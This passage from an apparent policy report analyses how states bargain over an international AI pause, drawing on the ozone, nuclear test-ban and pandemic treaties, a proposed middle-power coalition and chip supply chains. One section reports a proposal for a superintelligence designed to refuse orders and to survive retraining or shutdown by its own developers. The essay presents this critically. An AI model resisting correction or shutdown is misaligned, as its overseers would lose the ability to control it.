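The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals in 1986. No particular state had to ratify, so neither China nor India could block the treaty, and it entered into force without them in January 1989.

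The countries outside the Montreal Protocol mattered because they might use more CFCs as they industrialized. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records a warning from Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, when members met in London that June to strengthen the treaty. He noted that the existing members made and used over 90 percent of the controlled chemicals, but that two of the countries still outside had more than a third of the world's people. He thought no treaty could be meaningful unless such countries had incentives to industrialize without CFCs.

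Simple arithmetic supports him. If countries outside the treaty made 10 percent of the chemicals and increased their output by 10 percent a year, world output would return to its original level in about 24 years, even if every member stopped production immediately. China and India therefore resembled state C in the second row of the table, except that the 10 points they could add in 1990 would keep growing.

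Developing countries' threat to stay out of the ozone treaty was believable because CFCs were a cheap way to give their people refrigerators. India's delegate complained that the treaty's original text discriminated against developing countries. A delegate from another developing country said the country's CFC quota had forced it to turn away investors.

In London the members agreed that industrialized countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and they created a fund to help poorer countries follow. *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that the fund would have as much as $240 million for its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States. Of this, $160 million was the basic budget and the other $80 million depended on new countries joining, with about $40 million each intended for China and India. Britain likewise offered at least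 $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined.

The fund would pay the extra costs of complying with the treaty, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* required contributions to be additional to other aid. Developing countries held seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that ran the fund. They also had ten more years than rich countries to meet the limits. The amended treaty acknowledged that their compliance would depend on receiving the money and technology. If the help fell short, a developing country could notify the other members, who then could not begin proceedings against it until they had met to consider the problem.

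Technology was harder to agree on than money. Western companies were investing heavily in substitutes for CFCs, and a developing country's delegate complained that rich governments could ban the export of harmful technology but said they couldn't guarantee the transfer of harmless technology. After several days of heated talks, the members promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer technology on fair and favorable terms. This was less than a guarantee, but India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, and China's delegation both said they would urge their governments to join.

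China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. In the year after the London meeting, 17 countries joined, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Every member of the United Nations now belongs, and the fund has supplied well over $2.5 billion. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the world has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, and the United Nations (2018) expected the ozone layer to recover by around mid-century.

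It is less certain how much of this China and India won by staying out. The timeline in the Multilateral Fund's *The challenge* shows that the members had already promised developing countries help in the 1989 Helsinki declaration. But China and India were outside the treaty then too, and the conditional $80 million is good evidence that the members were willing to pay for those two countries' consent in particular. The sum was modest, about four cents for each of their roughly two billion inhabitants.

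They probably settled for so little partly because the treaty penalized countries that stayed out. It restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Since members made over 90 percent of the chemicals, a non-member would have had few places to buy or sell them. MIRI's draft AI agreement would similarly ban chip sales to non-members, but it lacks a fund of a stated size.

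Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also credits the talks that produced the fund and the technology rules with much of the treaty's success. He doubts that other environmental treaties can copy it, and doing so might be especially hard for an AI treaty. The ozone fund paid for substitutes, so an Indian factory could stop using CFCs and continue making refrigerators, but a country that gave up building frontier AI would have nothing equivalent to build instead. It would need access to models owned by foreign companies, and would want assurance that those companies could not cut off that access.

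Members still negotiate over the size of the fund now that every country has joined the treaty. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the treaty's technical experts put the fund's needs for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. In November the members agreed on $695 million, 57 percent of the lower estimate. Only $360 million of that is new money, and the rest is unspent money from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat considers the amount adequate. Still, a country that accepted an AI pause in return for regular payments should expect to argue over them every few years, probably with less leverage than before it joined.

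### Forty-four states with a veto over the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant explains in *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* (2026). These states took part in the last stage of the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had required ratification only by its three sponsors and any 40 other states.

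Britain, Russia and China pushed for a longer list of countries that had to ratify the test-ban treaty before it could take effect, because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. Their worry was reasonable, but the longer list allowed each of the latter three to block the treaty.

India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament by a fixed date, and they refused. In August 1996 it blocked the test-ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that had negotiated the text and that acts only by consensus. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the Assembly adopted it by a vote on September 10. The count was 158 to 3. India was still one of the 44 states that must all ratify the treaty before it enters into force,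 so it had a second veto, which it also used.

Nine of the 44 now stand in the way.

| States | Position on the treaty | What they kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 | The legal option to test, unused since 1992 |
| China | Signed, not ratified | The legal option to test, unused since 1996 |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023 | The same legal position as the United States |
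| Egypt, Iran and Israel | Signed, not ratified | No known concession |
| India and Pakistan | Never signed | Tests in 1998, followed by sanctions |
| North Korea | Never signed | Six tests from 2006 to 2017, followed by sanctions |

None of the nine has received anything like the ozone fund in return for its consent. India, Pakistan and North Korea did gain the freedom to test nuclear weapons without breaking the test-ban treaty. Whether the tests left them better off is debatable. Each learned more about its weapons, but India's tests prompted Pakistan to test its own within weeks.

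India got its best deal later, outside the test-ban treaty. When the main nuclear suppliers exempted it from their export rules in 2008, India repeated a voluntary promise not to test. It got civilian nuclear trade for a weaker commitment than the treaty would have required. But the United States promoted the exemption mainly because it wanted India as a partner, so a country of less strategic value could not count on similar treatment.

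Money, such as compensation for closing a test site, would do little to win over most of the nine because their decisions depend on what their rivals do. Pakistan refused to sign unless India did. Egypt has tied its position to Israel's nuclear weapons. Many observers expect China to wait for the United States, and Russia withdrew its ratification to match the American position.

The length of the list made failure likely from the start. If each of the 44 states had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify was about 10 percent. With only two states, it would have been 90 percent. Even if each of the 44 had a 99 percent chance, there was a 36 percent chance that at least one would refuse. In reality the decisions depend on one another, which could help if one ratification led to several more. So far the states have mostly used one another's refusals as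 reasons to wait.

Ratifications from other countries can't replace the missing ones. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 completed ratification in the Pacific region, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, but it brought the treaty no closer to entering into force because Tonga is not on the list of countries that must ratify it.

The treaty has still been useful despite the refusals. IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, says every country that signed the treaty is complying with it. No country except North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998. The members also went ahead with a worldwide network of sensors, which detected North Korea's tests. In effect, they have avoided much of the legal deadlock by acting as if the treaty were in force.

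This workaround has two weaknesses. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that a shortage of money threatens the monitoring. Members also cannot demand an inspection on another country's territory until the treaty takes effect. Sensors partly make up for this because they can detect an underground explosion from thousands of miles away. They could not detect a forbidden training run, so the lack of inspections would weaken an AI pause much more if the treaty had not taken effect. Its negotiators could reduce this danger by agreeing to apply the inspection rules provisionally during ratification, as the Vienna Convention allows.

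### Pathogens in return for vaccines

Developing countries often have the pathogen samples or genetic sequences that drug companies need to make vaccines against new diseases, because outbreaks often begin in countries that can't make vaccines themselves. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, explains that these countries worried they would hand over the samples and then have no access to the resulting products. This had happened at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

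Withholding samples had worked once before. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu viruses with the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Four years later the WHO's members adopted a framework under which flu vaccine makers sign contracts that reserve part of their pandemic production for the WHO. Indonesia won a lasting rule for all developing countries, though it covered only influenza.

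The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, would apply the same idea to other diseases (text in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 percent of its vaccines, tests and treatments for the disease as it produced them. It would have to donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. For example, a company that made 50 million doses a month would set aside 10 million, of which at least 5 million would be free. The WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

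Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) describes the fixed share of production as one of developing countries' key requests. They gained less on technology transfer, the last point in dispute. The treaty calls for transfers "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken, so it does not force any company to share its methods.

The developing countries also secured a rule that all parts of the system for sharing pathogens and benefits must start at the same time, so these countries would not have to hand over samples years before the vaccines were available. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries without nuclear weapons no such protection.

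However, the agreement leaves the details of the system to an annex that negotiators have not finished. They have not even defined "participating manufacturer" yet. If the participating companies made only half of the world's vaccines, their 20 percent would be 10 percent of the world's supply.

No country can sign the pandemic agreement until the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopts the annex. The agreement would then take effect once any 60 states had ratified it, a much easier condition to meet than the test ban's. If each of the 193 UN members had an independent 50 percent chance of ratifying, the agreement would almost certainly reach 60.

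The annex was due in May 2026, but the Assembly extended the talks by a year, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. A ninth round of negotiations ended on November 13 without agreement, so at the end of 2026 no country has a right to any doses under the agreement. The Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), and more rounds will follow in January, February and March.

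### Can countries really withhold a virus?

Much of the remaining dispute is over when manufacturers must promise to share. In December 2025 more than 80 states, most of them from the Africa Group and the 33-member Group for Equity, proposed standard contracts that would tie access to pathogens to enforceable benefits from the beginning. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the European Union (EU) and other industrialized countries objected to imposing full obligations at the earliest stages of research. They argued that this would slow development, burden small companies and encourage users to bypass the system.

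Under the Africa Group's proposal, countries or regions would keep control of their samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. The EU's proposal would rely more on existing laboratories and databases, with different conditions for different users. Both proposals include binding contracts and a way to trace where a sample came from, so the two sides are closer than the length of the talks suggests.

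The Africa Group's plan depends on whether its members can deny companies access. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for wider access to medicines, doubts that they can. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he argues that companies can get pathogens from other sources and that tracking how each company uses a sequence may be technically impractical. His objection fits the third row of the table, where either of two partners will do, because a disease that causes a pandemic soon reaches many countries and a company needs a sample from only one of them.

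Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, replied that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Pakistan's delegate as saying, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." This is a fair point about early warning, because only the country where an outbreak starts can share the first samples, and in a pandemic a few weeks matter. Love's argument is much stronger once the disease has spread.

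As a bloc, the developing countries have more power to stop the treaty than to obtain vaccines without one. An agreement under the WHO's constitution needs two-thirds of the votes in the Assembly, so 80 states can defeat the annex, though none could alone. They would find it harder to keep a pathogen from the world's drug companies, because states outside the bloc could share it. The United States, home to some of the largest of those companies, has left the WHO.

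Love would enforce the sharing of benefits when companies seek approval to sell their products, because governments have reliable leverage over them at that point. Governments then wouldn't have to prove where a company got a sequence. But the governments of large, rich markets have the most leverage over sales. A poor country that refused to approve a vaccine would mainly hurt its own people. Love's plan would work best if the EU and other large buyers used their market power to benefit other countries. The developing countries are demanding contracts partly because they don't want to depend on that.

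It is also not obvious that the developing countries should keep waiting for better terms. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports a warning from an EU negotiator, Americo Zampetti, that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement. Suppose the developing countries could take a deal worth 20 points now or hold out for one worth 30, at the risk of getting nothing. Holding out is the better choice only if the chance of getting the better deal is above two-thirds. If there is also a 10 percent chance that a pandemic arrives first and makes the deal worthless, the talks need about a 74 percent chance of success.

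### When refusal pays in a pause treaty

A country asking for compensation to join a pause would have the most leverage if the other members could start without it but would need it later. China and India were in that position in 1990. They could not wreck the ozone treaty by staying out, so its members had no reason to abandon it, but everyone could see that the two countries' future output of ozone-depleting chemicals would matter. An AI coalition might view a country with cheap electricity and plans for large data centers the same way.

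The payment has to cover what the country loses by joining without exceeding what its participation adds. In the model, C adds 10 points. If C loses 4 by complying, any payment between 4 and 10 leaves everyone better off. If it loses 12, no acceptable payment exists, and A and B should go ahead without it. Negotiators can lower the minimum payment a country will accept by penalizing refusal, as the ozone treaty did with its trade restrictions. If C would lose 4 points by complying but 3 by staying out, any payment above 1 is enough, though C may also resent the treaty and comply less willingly.

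Conditional pledges would also help. If a fund states how much more it will pay when a particular country joins, that country has a definite reason to sign, and donors have a reason to want its signature. The money should arrive in stages as the country complies, to discourage cheating. Some of the country's obligations could also depend on the payments, as they do in the ozone treaty, to protect the country.

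A refusal is most likely to block a treaty when the entry-into-force rule names many states and some of them object to the treaty's purpose. A government that regarded frontier AI as essential to its survival would not accept a pause in return for any side payment. Any list would have to include the United States and China, but adding any other state would need a strong justification. MIRI's draft has no such list, so by default it would give a veto even to states that the two powers had invited to the talks only as a courtesy.

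Negotiators could instead require the consent of a few essential states plus a number of others, without naming the others. A group of ten small countries could still demand compensation, but if one of them asked for too much, another could take its place. The small countries would dislike this rule and could respond by bargaining as a bloc. That would be easiest if they had the same demands and each could see that it would share in the benefits.

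Other countries will bypass a country that refuses consent if they can get what they need elsewhere. India vetoed the test-ban treaty in Geneva, but the General Assembly adopted it about a month later. In AI talks, a small country with a few ordinary data centers could expect to be bypassed in a similar way, while one that supplied equipment nobody else could make would be much harder to ignore.

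Delay would also weaken most countries that held out on an AI treaty. The countries that have delayed the pandemic annex will probably still find pathogens worth sharing in 2027, and so keep their leverage. In AI, the training that a treaty was meant to stop would continue during the talks, and the compute needed for a given capability would keep falling. A country that feared superintelligence would therefore harm itself by waiting two years for a better offer, while one that thought the danger was imaginary could wait much more easily and might get more for its signature.

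## A proposed coalition of middle powers and the benefits it could demand

A country can demand benefits in exchange for agreeing to a pause only if someone offers a treaty, and neither the United States nor China has offered one. The AI safety organizations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed that middle powers start without them by signing a binding agreement against superintelligence among themselves, then using trade to press the two superpowers to join. Middle powers are states with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the superpowers in frontier AI, such as India, Japan, Brazil and the larger members of the EU.

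### The Vassal's Wager

The argument for the coalition comes from a companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). It mainly considers a future in which AI takes over most of the work of AI research. The country with the best AI would then improve its AI fastest, so its lead would keep growing until it could defeat everyone else. Superpowers that expected this would race, and the race would end with one of them dominating the world, with a losing power starting a war to stop the leader, or with people losing control of the AI.

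A middle power is too small to win a race to superintelligence or to stop it alone. It could ally itself with one superpower, a strategy the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's independence. If the patron has a 50 percent chance of winning the race and an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the other conditions, the wager succeeds about 26 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.8³).

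Those are poor odds, but a neutral country would face the same risks of war and loss of control without a patron. Joining a coalition therefore makes sense only if it has a reasonable chance of stopping the race. If a good outcome is worth the same with a coalition as with a patron, and a failed coalition leaves its members with nothing, a country should join when it puts the chance of success above 26 percent. If members of a failed coalition could still find a patron, at half the usual odds, the threshold falls to about 15 percent.

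The wager also looks less reckless if AI progress levels off before any country gains overwhelming power. The paper models this scenario in less detail, but predicts that middle powers would still lose diplomatic influence if foreign companies automated large parts of their economies.

### Red lines and trade restrictions

Members of the coalition would adopt a system for checking that nobody is building superintelligence. The proposal suggests using the limits and inspections in MIRI's draft, and adds a way to pressure countries that stay out.

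Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also define red lines for increasingly dangerous kinds of AI research and set further penalties for crossing each one in advance, starting with tighter export controls and rising through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defense, because the agreement would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack. That claim has the same legal weakness as the one in MIRI's draft.

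All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so a superpower could not blame any single country for acting first. It would also know beforehand what penalty it would face for crossing a line. As the coalition grew, countries would lose more by staying outside it. The hope is that one superpower would eventually join to gain an advantage over the other, which would then face isolation unless it joined too.

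The import rule would also hurt the members. As long as the United States stayed out, they would have to restrict services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on which many of their companies already depend. They could use open-weight models instead, but the best of those are Chinese.

### Who could reach the thresholds

The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Before then, a government could sign to show it was willing, without taking on the full burden or provoking a superpower. The table uses World Bank figures for 2024, with GDP at market exchange rates.

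| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 17% | 6% | No |
| EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea | 29% | 9% | No |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Britain and sub-Saharan Africa | 22% | 22% | Yes |
| India, Japan, Britain, Brazil, Canada, Mexico, Australia, South Korea and Indonesia | 20% | 29% | Yes |

The EU alone almost meets the GDP threshold, and India alone almost meets the population threshold. Together they would meet both, but a fall of about 7 percent in the dollar value of the EU's output would put them below the GDP threshold. Both are hard to replace. The EU could bring in Britain and all of sub-Saharan Africa in place of India, while India would need eight other large economies to replace the EU. Each could therefore demand generous terms, like the indispensable states in the earlier bargaining model.

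The EU also normally needs all 27 member governments to agree before it can impose sanctions, so Washington could block the EU's penalties by winning over one of them.

India would be difficult to recruit early. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that India, South Korea and Singapore delay, hedge, align selectively and act as go-betweens for rival camps when they bargain over AI rules. In November 2026 India also joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on securing AI supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

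### Pressure on one member at a time

A critic of the proposal objected that Washington could press members separately and make leaving early attractive. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists ways Washington might do this, even in response to much milder cooperation. Washington could attach conditions to licenses for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its security relationships, or invoke Section 232, a trade law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds.

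One of the proposal's authors called this a good point and said the first version had not addressed it. The author suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the coalition would ultimately depend on its members' conviction. A government would be hard to tempt away if it believed that even a successful race would end with the United States taking over its country.

A member's concern about catastrophe matters more than penalties for leaving. Suppose a member values avoiding a catastrophe at 1,000 points, and its membership raises the chance of avoiding one by one percentage point. Staying is then worth 10 points to it, so it leaves if Washington threatens measures that would do it 15 points of harm. A penalty of more than 5 points for leaving would keep it in, but a government that foresaw this might never sign. If the government valued avoiding the catastrophe at 2,000 points,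 staying would be worth 20, and it would stay without any penalty. Few governments have shown anywhere near that much concern.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the plan is unworkable. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that it requires full commitment, offers no way to change course, and greatly rewards any member that defects. He sees no way an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and he doubts that overstretched governments would sacrifice their own interests for a global mission. He would rather see safety advocates help middle powers defend themselves against economic decline and the misuse of AI.

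This is persuasive as long as governments see AI mainly as an economic matter. But Leicht also thinks middle powers might try to halt AI development if they felt threatened enough. The coalition's prospects would then depend on whether these countries became alarmed early enough.

The critic also argued that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The author replied that sanctions could still slow the superpowers' projects and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence as a last resort. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but the companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, calls nuclear deterrence "exceedingly shaky" in this case because the red lines would be hazy and a country could not enforce them in small steps.

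### Helping the United States in return for access

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, also worries that superintelligence will leave middle powers at the mercy of the United States. It recommends that allied democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea help the United States beat China. In return, it says, they should insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

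To secure this, the allies could host data centers for AI companies, buy shares in those companies and support American foreign policy. If the United States still cut them off, they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand kill switches, which would let them destroy American data centers if the United States broke the deal.

As a final protection, the allies would ask for a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush them. Forethought admits that this might seem insane to Americans. To be binding, the design would have to survive any American attempt to retrain the system or switch it off, so the United States would be permanently handing political and military power to AI. The promise would also be hard to check, much as it is hard to predict who would win a civil war.

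The plan is a Vassal's Wager with better terms. It might improve the odds that the patron respects its allies, but it would not make the patron better at controlling superintelligence, and helping one side race could make war more likely. A government has good reason to prefer the plan to a pause if it considers the risks of war and loss of control small or thinks a pause is impossible, but not otherwise. Forethought proposes that the allies demand a slowdown if the United States is heading for total dominance, though it thinks Washington might refuse.

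The threat to turn to China is also becoming less believable. Japan, South Korea and Britain signed the November declaration too, and an American official expected Germany and the Netherlands to follow within a week (박, 2026, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and its signatories promised to protect sensitive AI technology from hostile actors. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling partners that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The draft does not name China, so it could also apply to a middle-power coalition.

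### Building frontier AI together

Middle powers could try to build frontier AI themselves instead of relying on a patron. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), published by an Oxford institute, calls them "bridge powers" and proposes that they pool their chips, researchers and data. It argues that a country acting alone must either depend on foreign AI or fall behind without it. (Adrien Abecassis, the first author, is not the David Abecassis who works at MIRI.)

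The cost of training is sensible to share because it does not rise with the number of countries that use the model. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. Ten countries splitting the cluster equally would pay about $2 billion each. Members could contribute money, hardware, data or staff in return for rights to the models. In its own proposal for middle-power cooperation, Brookings says major decisions should need a supermajority, so that no single country could dominate the group or block a decision.

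The bridge powers start far behind. By the blueprint's figures, the United States had AI computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, while the rest of the G7 had 79,000. The blueprint also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the United States and China, but that includes people born elsewhere who now work in California. The blueprint expected five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. Brookings now puts the first at roughly mid-2028, and the gigafactories would probably still run on American-designed chips.

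A joint project could make a pause harder or easier to negotiate. It would add another competitor whose consent the others would need, and limits like MIRI's would ban its main work. But its members would have something to give up in a negotiation, whereas a country that cannot build frontier AI gets little credit for promising not to. The project could also become the joint international laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues want to put in charge of very high-risk systems.

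### Leverage in the chip supply chain

A few middle powers already control parts of the AI chip supply chain that the superpowers need. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. South Korean companies lead in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Japan supplies wafers, specialized materials and production equipment.

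Chips already in data centers would keep working after a cutoff. The effect on new chips would depend on where in the supply chain the cutoff happened. If TSMC stopped shipping AI chips, American companies would notice within months. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip factories could keep using the machines they had, although these need spare parts and servicing.

Washington has powerful but limited ways to respond. Its foreign direct product rules extend American export controls to some equipment made abroad with American technology. The United States can use these rules to forbid a Dutch company from selling to China, but not to force the company to sell to American buyers. Washington could retaliate by withholding American parts, including the light source that an ASML subsidiary makes in California. That would hurt ASML badly, but it would also leave American chipmakers without new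 ASML machines.

Taiwan and South Korea are more exposed because they rely on the United States for their defense. Taiwan would take an extraordinary risk by cutting off its main protector while China claims its territory.

The United States could also replace its suppliers. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and the American company Micron makes high-bandwidth memory. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers' AI projects, but that the superpowers would probably build domestic supply chains within a few years. A three-year delay would matter much more if superintelligence were two years away than if it were fifteen.

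An embargo on both superpowers would also hurt the United States more, because China already has trouble buying the best chips. American officials would therefore see the coalition as helping Beijing. Leicht thinks that using chip leverage to halt AI would be "economically suicidal" for the countries that tried it. Brookings advises against treating these positions as weapons at all and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint.

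The coalition's leverage would be easier to use if the United States and China already wanted a pause. Those two countries could not monitor new chips without help from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which could ask for something in return without imposing an embargo.

### What a state could ask for

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) group the benefits that states could share into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the proceeds. A state negotiating over a pause could also ask for infrastructure and voting rights. The judgments in the table assume that inspectors are enforcing limits like those MIRI has proposed.

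| Request | Main cost to the giver | Would it spread dangerous capability? | Could the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Tax revenue or company profits | Very little | Yes, by stopping payments |
| Remote computing time | Chips its own companies could use | Some, unless operators check the work | Yes, at once |
| AI chips | Purchase price and loss of control | A lot, if they leave monitored buildings | Hardly |
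| Models on the company's servers | Running costs | Some, but the company can refuse requests | Yes, at once |
| Downloadable models | Lost sales and control | A lot, since users can remove safeguards | No |
| Power and internet connections | Construction | Very little | No |
| Votes | Control of the treaty | Only if voters loosen the limits | Rarely |

States could ask for money, either as a fixed payment or as a share of profits. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) cites the Windfall Clause as an example of benefit sharing. Under this profit-sharing proposal, companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. A pause might prevent those profits, so a fixed payment would be safer for a state that agrees to a pause in return for money. For scale, about one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, according to *The Case for Globally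 Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026), and giving each of them $100 a year would cost around $80 billion. That is a huge sum for an aid program, but only about a ninth of the $700 billion that Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest in 2026.

**Computing access.** Dennis and colleagues think frontier states will often be unwilling to buy chips for other governments. They suggest shared pools of computing power or subsidies for cloud services, which a provider can adjust or withdraw. Some cloud services give users direct control of remote hardware, while others offer only prepared tools. Direct control is more useful to skilled developers but harder to supervise. Even a modest gift would need monitoring, because 1,000 H100s are enough to break MIRI's training limit.

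**Model access.** Serving another customer costs an AI company relatively little, and the company can watch for misuse. The most valuable models, however, are also the most sensitive. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that recent advances have made middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity. They want strong models to find flaws in their own systems, but the same models could find flaws in other people's systems. Access is also easy to lose. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users until the government lifted the order.

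**Local infrastructure.** A data center on a country's own territory gives its government some physical control over the service. The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to negotiate for this. According to Chatham House, it gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for American data centers and advanced models. Countries with less to offer might get worse terms. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that middle-income states could end up hosting data centers in a low-value role.

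**Votes** cost no money, but they may be the benefit major powers are least willing to grant. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states with leverage over AI development would be most likely to get a council seat. A vote on the budget or the distribution of benefits would be easier to grant than one on the training limits, because it could not weaken the pause.

The benefits that are safest for the giver are often insecure for the recipient because the giver can withdraw them. A company can switch off remote access if a country cheats, but the company's government can also order a cutoff during an unrelated dispute. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce others. A recipient could reduce this danger by asking for several suppliers in different countries, a long notice period before any cutoff, and some benefits that nobody can take back.

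### Countries without a choke point

A country such as Malawi makes no advanced chips and would add almost nothing to the world's AI capacity by staying out of a treaty, so it would have very little to bargain with on its own. Trade rules could weaken its position further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a scheme in which states seeking certification would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

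The middle-power agreement would give poor countries unusual influence because whether it takes effect depends on its members' population as well as their economic output. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 16 percent of the world's population but only 2 percent of its output. A coalition led by Europe would need many African signatures for the agreement to take effect, unless India joined. African governments would therefore have the most to gain by negotiating as a bloc before India decided.

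Competition between the superpowers also helps poor countries, though the sums have been small. Dennis and colleagues note that an American partnership pledged $100 million in 2024 for AI access and training in developing countries, and that China makes "shared benefits" a principle of its AI initiative. If the two powers ran a pause together, they would have less reason to compete for other countries' support with such offers.

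Poor countries can also appeal to fairness. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their five arguments rests on human rights, including the right to share in scientific advancement in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They accept that this argument weakens once people's basic needs are met, that it is unclear who must pay, and that few people yet need AI to secure their rights. The argument is therefore stronger for clinics, schools and electricity than for access to the most advanced models.

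Those may be the better things to ask for anyway. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already available in most countries, so promising access to them would often add little. But only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and a study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 12 percent of rural residents there had internet access, compared with 47 percent of city residents. Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors begin immediately with digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, since both are useful and carry little risk. Poor countries could ask for the cables and power lines first, because a donor that later abandoned the treaty could not take them back.

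## How a pause would end and who would decide

Most of the benefits a country could get for joining a pause would end when the pause did. The major powers have even more at stake in how it ends. A country that leads in AI will hesitate to stop if a rival could keep it from ever restarting, while countries behind it will hesitate if the leader could restart whenever it liked.

Suppose, in the payoff model, that safety research during a pause has cut the risk of catastrophe to 0.2 percent, and the leader would still win a race 80 percent of the time. Racing is then worth about 82 points to the leader and 34 to the follower, while continuing the pause is worth 55 to each. If both have to agree to lift the pause, the follower will refuse unless the leader transfers at least 21 points to it. The leader gains 27 points by restarting, so it could do that and still come out ahead. At a risk of 1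 percent it couldn't, because it would gain only 18 points and the follower would lose 29, and a leader that foresaw being stuck in the pause this way might never sign the treaty.

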